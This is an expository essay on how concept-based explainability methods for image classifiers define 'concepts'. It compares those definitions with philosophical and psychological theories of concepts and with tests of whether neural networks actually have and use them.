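# What counts as a concept in concept-based explainability

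## Concept-based explanation and the terms it needs

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to help people understand the outputs of trained models. Its methods describe what a neural network does in terms such as "striped", "wheel" or "sarcastic", whereas older methods use parts of the raw input, such as individual pixels or words. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a score for each class in a fixed list.

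When an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "zebra", the usual tool for explaining the score is a heat map (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which colours each pixel by its importance to the score. One common method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel. If the map highlights the animal's flank, nobody can tell from it whether the stripes, the black and white colouring or the horse-like outline mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels.

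Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the same problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The attribution map marked the head as most relevant, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour, shape or both had been decisive. Comparing species hardly helped, because the maps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird. The user learns where the important pixels are but has to guess what the network detected there. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue more generally that pixel weights may explain a prediction at the wrong level of abstraction, since people tend to reason with groupings of similar things. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026),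 in *ConEx*, still give much the same reason for proposing a new method.

There is some evidence that people misjudge what a network relied on when they read a heat map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The networks differed in how often the caption named the wrong thing. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. They then showed heat maps to 50 crowd workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The result shows that people can find a heat map informative while learning almost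 nothing from it, but it comes from a small test of two kinds of heat map, in a paper that promotes a rival method, so it may not hold for heat maps in general.

### Layers, activations and probes

A network computes its scores in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. A unit is a single neuron or channel (in image networks, a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the picture). The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is the activation. A list of *m* numbers can be treated as a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the activation space. The function *f_l* : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ maps the *n* numbers of an image to its activation at layer *l*. In the later layers of good image classifiers, photographs that look alike to people tend to be near each other in activation space.

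A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. To build one for "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the network, and record the activation *z* for each. They then look for weights *w* and an offset *b* such that

*w · z + b* > 0 for the striped photographs and *w · z + b* < 0 for the rest,

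where *w · z* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary through activation space. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, towards the striped side, is what Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. In some of their tests 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to find a usable one.

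A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell striped photographs from others, but not that the rest of the network uses that information when it computes the zebra score. Much loose talk about networks "having" concepts comes from confusing these two claims.

Researchers can apply concepts to a model after training or build them in from the start. A post-hoc method explains a trained network without changing it. An explainable-by-design model has the concepts in its architecture, so its predictions pass through them. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one layer has a unit for each named concept, and the network computes the class from that layer. A post-hoc study of the zebra classifier might find that it doesn't respond to stripes, or the probe might detect something that merely tends to accompany stripes, such as grassland. A by-design model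 has a "striped" unit because someone put it there, but the unit's value may not reflect stripes alone. Building concepts in can also require many labels. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) put the number at up to one per concept per sample, so 50 concepts and 10,000 photographs could need half a million labels.

### Extension and intension, vehicle and content

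The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "striped" includes zebras, barber's poles and some shirts. The intension is the concept's meaning, which consists of the conditions for falling under it and its relations to other concepts. For "striped", the condition is roughly having alternating bands of contrasting colour, and one of the relations is that stripes are a kind of pattern. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) treats an intension as a set of properties that a thing must have together. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) gives the example of ZEBRA, which it spells out as HORSELIKE and STRIPED.

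Two concepts can share an extension and differ in intension. If the photographs in a collection that show stripes are exactly those that show zebras, then "striped" and "zebra" pick out the same pictures, and we can't tell which concept a network has learned from how it sorts them. Telling the two apart requires a different picture, such as one of a striped shirt or of a zebra with its stripes painted over.

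Philosophers who write about representation separate the vehicle, the internal item that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. If one unit in the zebra classifier has the job of registering stripes, the unit is the vehicle and the property of being striped is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use "concept" in both ways too. "We found the stripe concept in layer 12" must be about a vehicle, because layer 12 contains numbers rather than stripes, whereas "The network learned the concept of stripes" is about content. A researcher could have good evidence for the claim about content without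 knowing which vehicle is responsible.

### The missing definition

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. Poeta and colleagues reviewed work published between 2017 and July 2023 and found very different definitions, the broadest of which allows "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". They sort concepts into four types. Their examples are about birds, but the types also apply to zebras.

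| Type | What it is | In a zebra classifier | When researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | An attribute or abstraction that people define | "Striped", usually with labelled photographs | After training, or built in |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of similar samples that the network learns | A group of image patches that turn out to show black and white bands | After training, or built in |
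| Prototype | A training sample, or part of one, that the network's weights encode | One patch of flank from one training photograph | Built in only |
| Textual concept | A piece of a written description of the class, turned into numbers | "An animal with black and white stripes" | Built in only, so far |

The typology is useful for sorting the methods, but its four entries are different kinds of thing. "Striped" is a property, a cluster is a set, a patch of flank is a piece of a particular photograph, and a phrase is a bit of language. The typology mostly records where each concept came from. The survey counts prototypes as concepts only because they are higher-level than raw input features. Its glossary defines a concept as a human-understandable abstraction, which is a poor fit for the clusters, since they aren't built to resemble human-defined concepts and some of them may not resemble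 anything a person would recognise. Later authors often just pick a type. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), for example, notes that several definitions exist and adopts the symbolic one.

In an appendix, Poeta and colleagues offer a formal definition meant to cover all four types. It comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a record of which objects have which attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects (its extension) with a set of attributes (its intension), where the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. Suppose the objects are a zebra, a horse and a striped shirt, and the attributes are "striped" and "hoofed". The zebra and the shirt are the striped objects, and "striped" is the only attribute they share, so ({zebra, shirt}, {striped})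 is a formal concept. If the shirt is removed, the only striped object is the zebra, which is also hoofed, so "striped" is part of a formal concept only together with "hoofed". The definition is exact, but it makes a concept depend on which other objects are in the dataset, and most people would not say that removing a shirt changes the concept of stripes.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, take a more modest line. "A precise definition of a concept is not easy", they write, and instead they list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have, without claiming that the list is complete:

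- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel may fail this, while a patch of zebra skin passes.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. Examples of "black and white striped" all have black and white stripes.
- Importance: the concept's presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class.

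Their method cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups the segments whose activations lie close together, and treats each group as a concept. Coherency was easy to achieve. When thirty people had to spot the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time with the method's groups and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. Shared meaning was harder to achieve, since when participants described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the most popular word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They could all see that the pictures belonged together but disagreed about what the pictures showed. This is again the gap between extension and intension, because a handful of examples can fit more than one meaning.

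Importance differs from the other requirements on the list because it is not a property of a concept alone. Stripes matter for zebras and not for cabs, but "striped" is the same concept in both cases. If importance were part of the definition, nobody could report that a network does not use the concept "striped", because "striped" would not be a concept for that network. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the requirement to explanations, but it is also unclear what the concept has to be important to. For basketball pictures, the most important concept their method found was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys are not necessary to the class, since people can play basketball without them, but they appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected, and the network had come to rely on them. The researchers also tested whether a class's top concepts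 were sufficient for the network to recognize it, by pasting pieces of them at random onto a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these scrambled images correctly for 20 of 100 classes, including zebra, where patches of skin were enough without a whole animal.

In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) collect several more definitions for computer vision. One, which they attribute to Poeta and colleagues, makes a concept a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision. Another, which they call the most common and adopt themselves, makes it any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or the combination "fluffy ear". An entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, would also count. A third treats a concept as a meaningful region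 of an image. In symbolic AI, which works with explicit logical rules, a concept is something that can be written as a logical predicate and is characterised by its relations to other concepts.

The definitions give different results even in simple cases. A patch of flank is a region, but "striped" is a property of a region. A stripe detector that the network never uses would meet the definition that requires a description in words but not the one that requires relevance to the decision. Only the predicate definition, of the four, centres on relations, which matter when concepts combine. Lee and colleagues mention the known problem that finding "fluffy" and finding "ear" does not amount to finding a fluffy ear. Similarly, a photograph of a brown horse in front of a striped awning contains both "horselike" and "striped" without showing a zebra.

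*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to clarify these terms, defines a concept mathematically as a function *c* : 𝒳 → [0,1], which assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It splits the network at a chosen layer into a first part *h*, which produces the activation, and a second part *g*, which turns the activation into a prediction. Two maps then stand in for the concept inside the network. The first, *π*, turns the activation into an internal representation, which may be a single number or a grid of numbers, and the second, *σ*, turns that representation into a score between 0 and 1. Detecting "striped" means finding *π* and *σ* such that *σ(π(h(x)))* is close to *c(x)* for each photograph *x*.

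This definition separates a concept from whatever encodes it, much as philosophers separate content from vehicle, and it lets one notation cover both post-hoc and by-design methods. But it specifies only the form of a concept. "Has an odd number of dark pixels" is a function from images to {0,1}, so it qualifies as a concept just as "striped" does. The paper's introduction describes concepts as human-understandable properties, but the formal definition doesn't require them to be understandable.

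### Three questions for any definition

An input could fall under a concept because an annotator judges that it does, because it is similar to a set of examples, because it belongs to a cluster, or because it meets a stated condition. These criteria can classify the same input differently. For example, an annotator would probably say that a white horse standing in the shadow of a slatted fence isn't striped, while a cluster of activations might well include it with the zebras.

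Researchers have looked for concepts in single units, directions, clusters and regions of activation space. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the activations of the relevant inputs, which makes it something in the network. If a concept is instead an attribute that people specify, it exists whether or not any network encodes it, and it may not be found anywhere in a given network.

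Definitions differ on whether a person must be able to understand a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues require this by making meaningfulness a condition. Lee and colleagues say that a network should ideally use the concepts people use, but they grant that unsupervised methods may find groupings nobody can interpret. The formal definition that Kůr and colleagues give has no such condition. If the zebra classifier relied on a regularity of texture that no language has a word for, that regularity would be a concept under their definition but not under one that requires meaningfulness.

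## What philosophers and psychologists mean by a concept

Philosophers have argued since Plato about what makes a thing fall under a concept, and psychologists have run experiments on the question for several decades. Both are mostly concerned with human thought. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thoughts that can be recombined. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either in a different thought. There is disagreement about what kind of thing a concept is. Many psychologists take it to be a mental representation, while philosophers who follow Gottlob Frege take it to be a meaning that many people can grasp but that exists outside anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this issue from the question of how concepts are structured, on which most of the well-known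 theories differ.

### Definitions

On the classical view, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this view as the claim that every complex concept has an analysis, a set of conditions that are individually necessary (a thing must meet each one to fall under the concept) and jointly sufficient (meeting them all is enough). The conditions must pick out the right things in every possible world, not only in this one.

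The best support for the view comes from mathematics. Lieto (2019), in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, uses the triangle as an example: a polygon with three corners and three sides is a triangle, and nothing else is. Definitions also combine easily, since the conditions for "red triangle" are those for "red" plus those for "triangle". Socrates asks for definitions of this kind in Plato's dialogues, and *The Encyclopedia of the Mind* also attributes the view to Locke and Bertrand Russell.

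Attempts to define concepts have a poor record outside mathematics. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that few successful definitions have been found. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". He could find no feature that all games have in common, only what he called family resemblances, where some games are alike in one way and others in another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization*, his point was that people impose a definition on a category when they use it, to suit their goals at the time. People often read him instead as proposing a new theory, in which a thing is a game if it is similar enough to other games.

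### Typical members

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for such resemblances in six everyday categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicle. They took 20 members of each, from obvious ones ("chair") to doubtful ones ("telephone", as furniture). Four hundred students each received six of the words and had 90 seconds per word to list the item's attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added some to other members for which they were plainly true.

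In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even a universal attribute could be useless as a definition, since "you eat it" was true of every fruit but is also true of bread.

To measure family resemblance, Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute one point for every member of the category that had it, then scored each member by adding up the points of its attributes. A member scores highly if many others share its attributes. They ranked the members by score and compared this ranking with other people's judgments of how good an example of the category each member was. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. They also proposed an explanation for why people feel sure that a definition must exist. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in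 common and the five least typical had 2, so anyone who thinks of cars and trucks on hearing "vehicle" will find many attributes that all vehicles seem to share.

In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch collected many other effects of typicality. People agree on which members are good examples of a category even when they disagree about its boundaries. They confirm that a member belongs more quickly when it is typical, and children learn typical members first. English speakers can say that a penguin is "technically a bird", but it would be odd to say that a robin is "technically a bird".

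These results led to the prototype theory, which holds that a concept represents the category's best instance. In simple versions, the representation is a list of typical features with a weight for each. Rosch was more careful than many who cite her, and called "the prototype" of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction" because she had measured only people's judgments of how typical things are. Those judgments rule out some theories, such as any that predicts equally fast answers for robins and penguins, but they don't settle whether the mind stores an average, a list of features or a set of examples. Treating a prototype as the average of a category's members is one narrow reading, which Rosch and Mervis attribute to the psychologist Stephen Reed.

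Rosch also came to doubt the attributes that people listed in her studies, because some depended on people already knowing the category. Nobody would pick out a "seat" on an object without seeing it as a chair, and a piano is large for furniture but small next to a building.

Typicality doesn't refute definitions either. Most people would call 7 a better example of an odd number than 447, though both fully meet the definition, and Rosch and Mervis allow for family resemblance in categories that have formal criteria. The best-known difficulty for prototypes is combining them. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is a less typical pet than a dog and a less typical fish than a trout, so combining the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" doesn't produce the prototype of "pet fish". *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) describes the same conflict between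 combination and typicality in artificial intelligence, where logical languages that combine concepts well handle typicality badly.

### Remembered examples

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new item using the stored examples it brings to mind by resemblance, without any summary of the category. Similarity is multiplied across features. Suppose each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. An item that differs from one stored example in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, while an item that differs from both in two features has a total of only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Both items have four mismatches, so a rule that counted mismatches would treat them alike, but here one close match adds more similarity than two moderate ones. Four experiments supported this kind of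 rule.

Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, gives the theory a more general form. Each example is a point in a psychological space, and the distance between items *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = [ Σₘ *w*ₘ |*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ|^*r* ]^(1/*r*),

where *x*ᵢₘ is the value of item *i* on dimension *m*. The weights *w*ₘ add up to 1 and represent how much attention the person pays to each dimension. With *r* = 1 the formula adds up the weighted differences, and with *r* = 2 it gives a straight-line distance. Similarity shrinks as distance grows:

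*s*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−*c* · *d*(*i*, *j*)^*p*).

The number *c* measures how sharply the person tells items apart. Nosofsky suggests *p* = 1 for items that are easy to distinguish and *p* = 2 for items that people often confuse. The probability of putting item *i* in category A is then

P(A | *i*) = *b* · S_A / [ *b* · S_A + (1 − *b*) · S_B ],

where S_A is the sum of the item's similarities to all the stored members of A, S_B is the same sum for B, and *b* is any bias towards answering "A".

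Summed similarity can favour a different category from the one a prototype would choose. Suppose the abnormal readings on a gauge (category A) are 0 and 10, and the normal readings (category B) are 5 and 6. The average of A is 5 and the average of B is 5.5, so a prototype model assigns a reading of 5 to A. With summed similarity, using *c* = 1, *p* = 1 and no bias, the same reading is at distance 5 from both members of A, which gives S_A = 2 · exp(−5) ≈ 0.013. It is at distances 0 and 1 from the members of B, which gives S_B = 1 + exp(−1) ≈ 1.368. The probability of B is therefore 1.368 / 1.381, or about 0.99.

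| Item | True category | Category with the nearest average | Probability of the true category by summed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 0.99 |
| 5 | B | A | 0.99 |
| 6 | B | B | 0.99 |
| 10 | A | B | 0.98 |

Sorting by the nearer average puts two of the four original items in the wrong category. The split between the two methods doesn't depend on the item at 5 being a stored example, since a new item at 5.2 is also nearer to A's average but has a probability of 0.99 for B. The choice of *c* matters more. If *c* is 0.1, meaning the person can hardly tell positions apart, the probability of B for the item at 5 drops to 0.61.

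Nosofsky tested the formula with 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line inside them. One group of students learned to identify each figure, and he used their mistakes to work out where the figures lay in psychological space. He then predicted how four other groups would sort the same figures into two categories, estimating only *c*, the attention weights and the bias separately for each group. The predictions were accurate, and it was important that the attention weights could change with the task, because differences in angle had to count for more in a group that sorted by angle. However, he analysed only the students who had learned reasonably well, 41 out of 83 in the angle task.

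People do much more with concepts than sort semicircles. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* reports that the psychologist Gregory Murphy holds that there are no exemplar theories of concepts. One reason for doubt is that stored examples explain how someone recognises a dog, but it is much less clear how they would explain the knowledge that all dogs are animals, or the ability to think about a dog the size of a house.

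### Theories and atoms

Prototypes and exemplars both depend on similarity. In 1985 Murphy and Douglas Medin, who had earlier proposed the exemplar theory with Schaffer, argued that similarity is too loose to explain why a concept groups the things it does. A plum and a lawnmower have any number of attributes in common, such as weighing less than ten tonnes. They proposed that people's theories about the world determine which attributes matter. On the theory view, as Lieto sets it out, the concept CAT gets its identity from its role in a person's mental theory of zoology, or else it is itself a small theory about cats. Such a theory includes attributes, such as having wings and flying in the case of birds, and also causal and explanatory relations, such as the fact that birds fly by means of their wings.

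The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Frank Keil, who asked people about animals that had been transformed in unusual ways. A dog made to look like a raccoon is closer to the typical raccoon and to most remembered raccoons, but people who believe that something hidden makes a dog a dog will still call it a dog. A defender of prototypes could add "was born to dogs" as a heavily weighted feature, but would then have to explain the weight, and the obvious explanation is a belief about how animals come to be what they are.

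The best-known difficulty for the theory view is that people's theories differ. If everything a person believes about dogs determines their concept DOG, then a child and a vet have different concepts, and it is hard to explain how they can disagree about the same thing.

Jerry Fodor's atomism avoids that problem by denying that most concepts have any structure. For Fodor, the concept that goes with a word like "dog" is a mental symbol without parts. It means *dog* because of a lawful connection between dogs and the symbol's occurrence in the mind, whatever else the thinker believes about dogs. The child and the vet can therefore share it. His main argument was that thought works by combining concepts, and prototypes don't combine in the right way, as the pet fish shows, so concepts can't be prototypes.

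But a symbol without parts does not explain why people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds. It is also hard to see how anyone could learn such a symbol by building it out of simpler ones, and Fodor at one time accepted that even a concept like CARBURETTOR might be innate. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) proposes a compromise in which the concept is an atom linked to several kinds of structure. A prototype could then explain quick recognition without being the concept's meaning.

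### Regions in a space

Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) treats concepts geometrically. It represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or size, and similar things lie close together. Dimensions that can't occur separately, such as hue and brightness, form a domain, in this case colour.

For Gärdenfors, a natural *property* is a convex region of a single domain, such as colour. A region is convex if, for any two points in it, every point between them is in it too. If two shades are both red, for example, all the shades between them are red. A natural *concept* usually involves several domains. APPLE has regions for colour, shape, taste and other domains, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated, such as that redder apples tend to be sweeter. People often summarise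 his claim as "natural concepts are convex regions", which leaves out the distinction between properties and concepts.

Assigning each point to its nearest prototype, measured by straight-line distance, produces convex regions. A point *x* is nearer to prototype *p* than to prototype *q* when |*x* − *p*|² < |*x* − *q*|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |*x*|² leaves a linear condition, so the points nearer to *p* form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The region belonging to *p* is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each other prototype, and it is convex because any overlap of convex sets is convex.

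The best evidence for convexity comes from colour. Gerhard Jäger analysed colour names from speakers of 110 languages and found that the categories were close to convex. The main difficulty is that convexity depends on the choice of dimensions. The abnormal gauge readings at 0 and 10 cannot form a convex region that excludes the normal readings at 5 and 6, which lie between them. If the dimension is instead the distance from 5.5, the abnormal readings move to 5.5 and 4.5, both normal readings move to 0.5, and each category is convex. Anyone who claims that a concept is convex therefore needs an independent reason for using those dimensions. Human vision provides one for colour, but nobody knows what the dimensions would be for "justice" or "sarcasm".

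### Whether the theories have one subject

Edouard Machery argued in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that these theories are not really rivals, because people store prototypes, exemplars and theories for the same category and use them in different processes. In his view, the three have too little in common for psychologists to discover general truths about "concepts", so he recommended that psychology give up the word.

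Experiments support the premise that people use more than one kind of representation. Lieto and colleagues summarise studies of reaction times and categorization in which some people used exemplars, a few relied on prototypes and others used both. These findings do not establish Machery's conclusion that the word "concept" should be dropped. A person's prototype of a dog, memories of particular dogs and beliefs about dogs are all about dogs, and one can correct another. Lieto's computer system links its different representations to a single entry for DOG. It first searches for a sufficiently similar remembered example and otherwise takes the closest prototype or example. He proposes an extension in which theory-like knowledge can override the prototype. The design shows that the different kinds can work together without anyone dropping the word, but it is not evidence about how people combine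 them.

### What explanation methods take for granted

When designers of explanation methods decide what falls under a concept, they usually adopt one of these theories without mentioning it. Holmberg (2022) is an exception. In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, he matches human-understandable concepts "to some extent" with prototype theories, which treat a concept as a summary, and a network's internal knowledge with exemplar theories, which treat a concept as remembered instances. The second match is doubtful because a trained classifier keeps weights and doesn't normally store its training pictures. Researchers who measure the convexity of regions in networks also name their source, Gärdenfors. The other matches in this table are inferences from how the methods work.

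| Explanation practice | Theory it assumes | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of attributes, as in a concept bottleneck model | Classical view | If the network adds up weighted attributes, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, as in a prototype theory's list of features |
| Prototype networks, and averages of a concept's activations | Prototype view | A network's "prototype" is often a piece of one training picture, and an average is only one reading of the word |
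| Sets of examples | Exemplar view | A probe learns a boundary from the examples and then discards them |
| Convex regions of activation space | Conceptual spaces | The axes of activation space need not be qualities such as hue or size |

These assumptions can change the result. If a layer had only one unit, with activations of 0 and 10 for the two items in category A and 5 and 6 for the two in category B, neither averages nor a linear probe could separate the categories. With one unit, a linear probe is a single cut-off, which can classify at most three of the four items correctly, whereas summed similarity classifies all four correctly. A researcher who used the probe might report that the concept was missing from the layer, when the probe failed only because its boundary had to be straight.

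Holmberg also tried out the classical view on users. He showed ten participants, mostly students, heat maps for pictures of animals and asked whether it helped to sort the visible parts into necessary and sufficient ones. In his example, tusks are sufficient for recognising an elephant but not necessary, because not all female Indian elephants have them. Only one participant was even cautiously positive. The others found the exercise puzzling or uncomfortable because the answers seemed subjective. Ten people is very few, but Rosch and Mervis's students also had little success finding attributes that every member of a category shares.

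None of the practices in the table captures the relations that the theory view emphasises, such as how parts are arranged. "Striped, hoofed, horselike" describes a zebra, but it could also describe a heap of zebra parts. For some networks the list may be a complete account, since Ghorbani and colleagues found that scattered patches of zebra skin were enough for the classifier they studied to identify a zebra. But a reader will probably imagine a whole animal, and so assume that the network represents how the parts fit together, which it may not.

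A list of features also leaves out cause and effect. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* uses the example of a rooster that crows before sunrise. A list containing "crowing" and "sunrise" accurately records that the two occur together, but not whether silencing the rooster would delay the dawn. Similarly, an explanation that gives "mask-like face" and "ringed tail" as the reasons for the label "raccoon" does not show whether the network treats them as signs of a raccoon or as all there is to being one. The disguised dog would distinguish these two possibilities, and a person with even a rudimentary theory of animals would understand that the disguise does not make it a raccoon.

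## When a neural network can be said to have a concept

Researchers disagree about what a network needs in order to have the concept "raccoon", though hardly anyone would require a theory of animals. The weakest requirement is that a probe can detect the concept from the network's activations. This is too weak on its own, because a good enough classifier can also detect stripes from the raw pixels of a photograph, and a photograph doesn't have the concept of stripes. Detection by a linear probe is a stricter requirement, since it usually works only if earlier layers have already separated striped things from the rest, but later layers may still not use that separation.

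### Being active and making a difference

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids defining "concept" and starts from two things that concepts do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and someone who has learned it can tell which, at least roughly. It also makes certain tasks possible. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen, and she may have learned it only in part, if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben turns these roles into two conditions. A part *U* of a model represents a learned concept *C* if both of these hold:

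- Coactivation: *U* is active when the model receives instances of *C*.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating *U* takes away or changes the role of *C* in the prediction.

The part can be a unit, a set of weights or some combination of these. Freiesleben uses "represent" in a sense that implies nothing about minds, as when the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity and a larger *m* leads to a larger predicted pull.

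Some units meet the coactivation condition but have only a weak functional role. Freiesleben describes experiments in which researchers matched units of image classifiers to concepts such as "airplane" and then removed those units. Accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) give the example of a bird classifier with a unit that supposedly represents wings, and argue that removing such a unit changes the predictions little or not at all.

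Freiesleben counts these results as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. They are weaker evidence about the network as a whole, because one network had as many as 37 units that matched "airplane", and removing one could leave the same information in the other 36. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little damage, but this is his extrapolation.

A part can also have the functional role without the coactivation. Suppose unit A outputs 1 for striped pictures and 0 for all others, unit B outputs 1 for every picture, and the next layer adds max(0, A + B − 1) to the zebra score. This term equals A, so stripes raise the score. If B is set to zero, the term becomes max(0, A − 1), which is 0 for every picture. Removing B therefore stops stripes from affecting the score, even though B carries no information about stripes. Since B is active on every striped picture,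 coactivation has to mean that the part is more active on instances of the concept than on other inputs.

### Unit tests on invented shapes

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) derived four tests from Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts. They generated pictures of 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal row.

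The researchers used five image networks, including three that other groups had already trained on large collections of pictures. A linear classifier predicted the class from each network's output, and separate linear probes detected the layout, shape and outline. To remove a concept, the researchers found the direction in activation space that best separated its instances and removed the variation in activations along it.

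| Test | What the researchers did | Result needed to pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changed one property of a picture, such as ovals to rectangles, and kept everything else the same | The predicted class changes to match | About 98% correct |
| Shared type | Trained a probe for layout on some classes and tested it on others | The probe still works | About 75% correct with the fewest training classes, better with more |
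| Modularity | Removed layout from the activation | The probes lose layout but still find shape and outline | Largely passed |
| Causal role | Removed layout, then had the classifier name the class | The classifier has to guess the layout but still gets shape and outline right | All five networks failed |

After the removal, the probe could no longer find the layout, but the classifier still named classes with the right layout far more often than chance. It must have relied on something in the activation that the probe did not use. A researcher who had stopped at the modularity test would have shown that a probe can find the concept, that the concept carries over to new combinations, and that it can be removed cleanly, but would have had no evidence that the network's predictions depend on it.

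Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations for the failure. The networks may encode "horizontal ovals" as a single item, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and the classifier may use only the combined item. Or the removal method may have missed some information about layout, since they flattened only one direction and others could also carry it. When they flattened more directions, accuracy fell for every concept, including those they were trying to keep. They therefore treat the failure as a finding about the networks and the removal method together.

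Lovering and Pavlick also showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new pictures. The majority answer was right only 63% of the time, largely because the fuzzy outlines were hard to see. They don't conclude that people lack the concept "fuzzy". Someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk in bad light still has the concept of a cat, so a wrong classification doesn't by itself show that a concept is missing.

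### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses an image generator in which David Bau and colleagues found units that were active where the picture contained trees. Switching off more of these units caused the generator to produce fewer trees. Together, the units meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, but Boge denies that the generator has the concept "tree".

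He sets fairly modest requirements for concepts himself. They must be stable representations that can change with experience, connect to other meaningful representations and explain what their owner can do. He accepts an argument that Alex, a parrot, had concepts. Alex could answer whether two objects had the same colour or the same shape, even when the objects and colours were new to the tests. To have the concept of one colour in this sense, an animal needs at least a contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that it can combine with colours.

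Boge thinks networks have something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. Given a set of tasks *T*, something in the network is a functional concept proxy if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in *T*, but not in at least one task outside *T*. The definition is deliberately broad, and Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", because engineers built one in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built in.

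Boge's evidence that the generator has only proxies comes from its mistakes, since some of its units put vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges into its pictures. A person would never learn that smudges belong in a bedroom, so he infers that the generator has learned which patches of pixels occur together rather than what a bed is. He thinks that crediting it with another concept, "greyish-violet smudge", would stretch the word too far, because correlations between pixels explain the pictures just as well.

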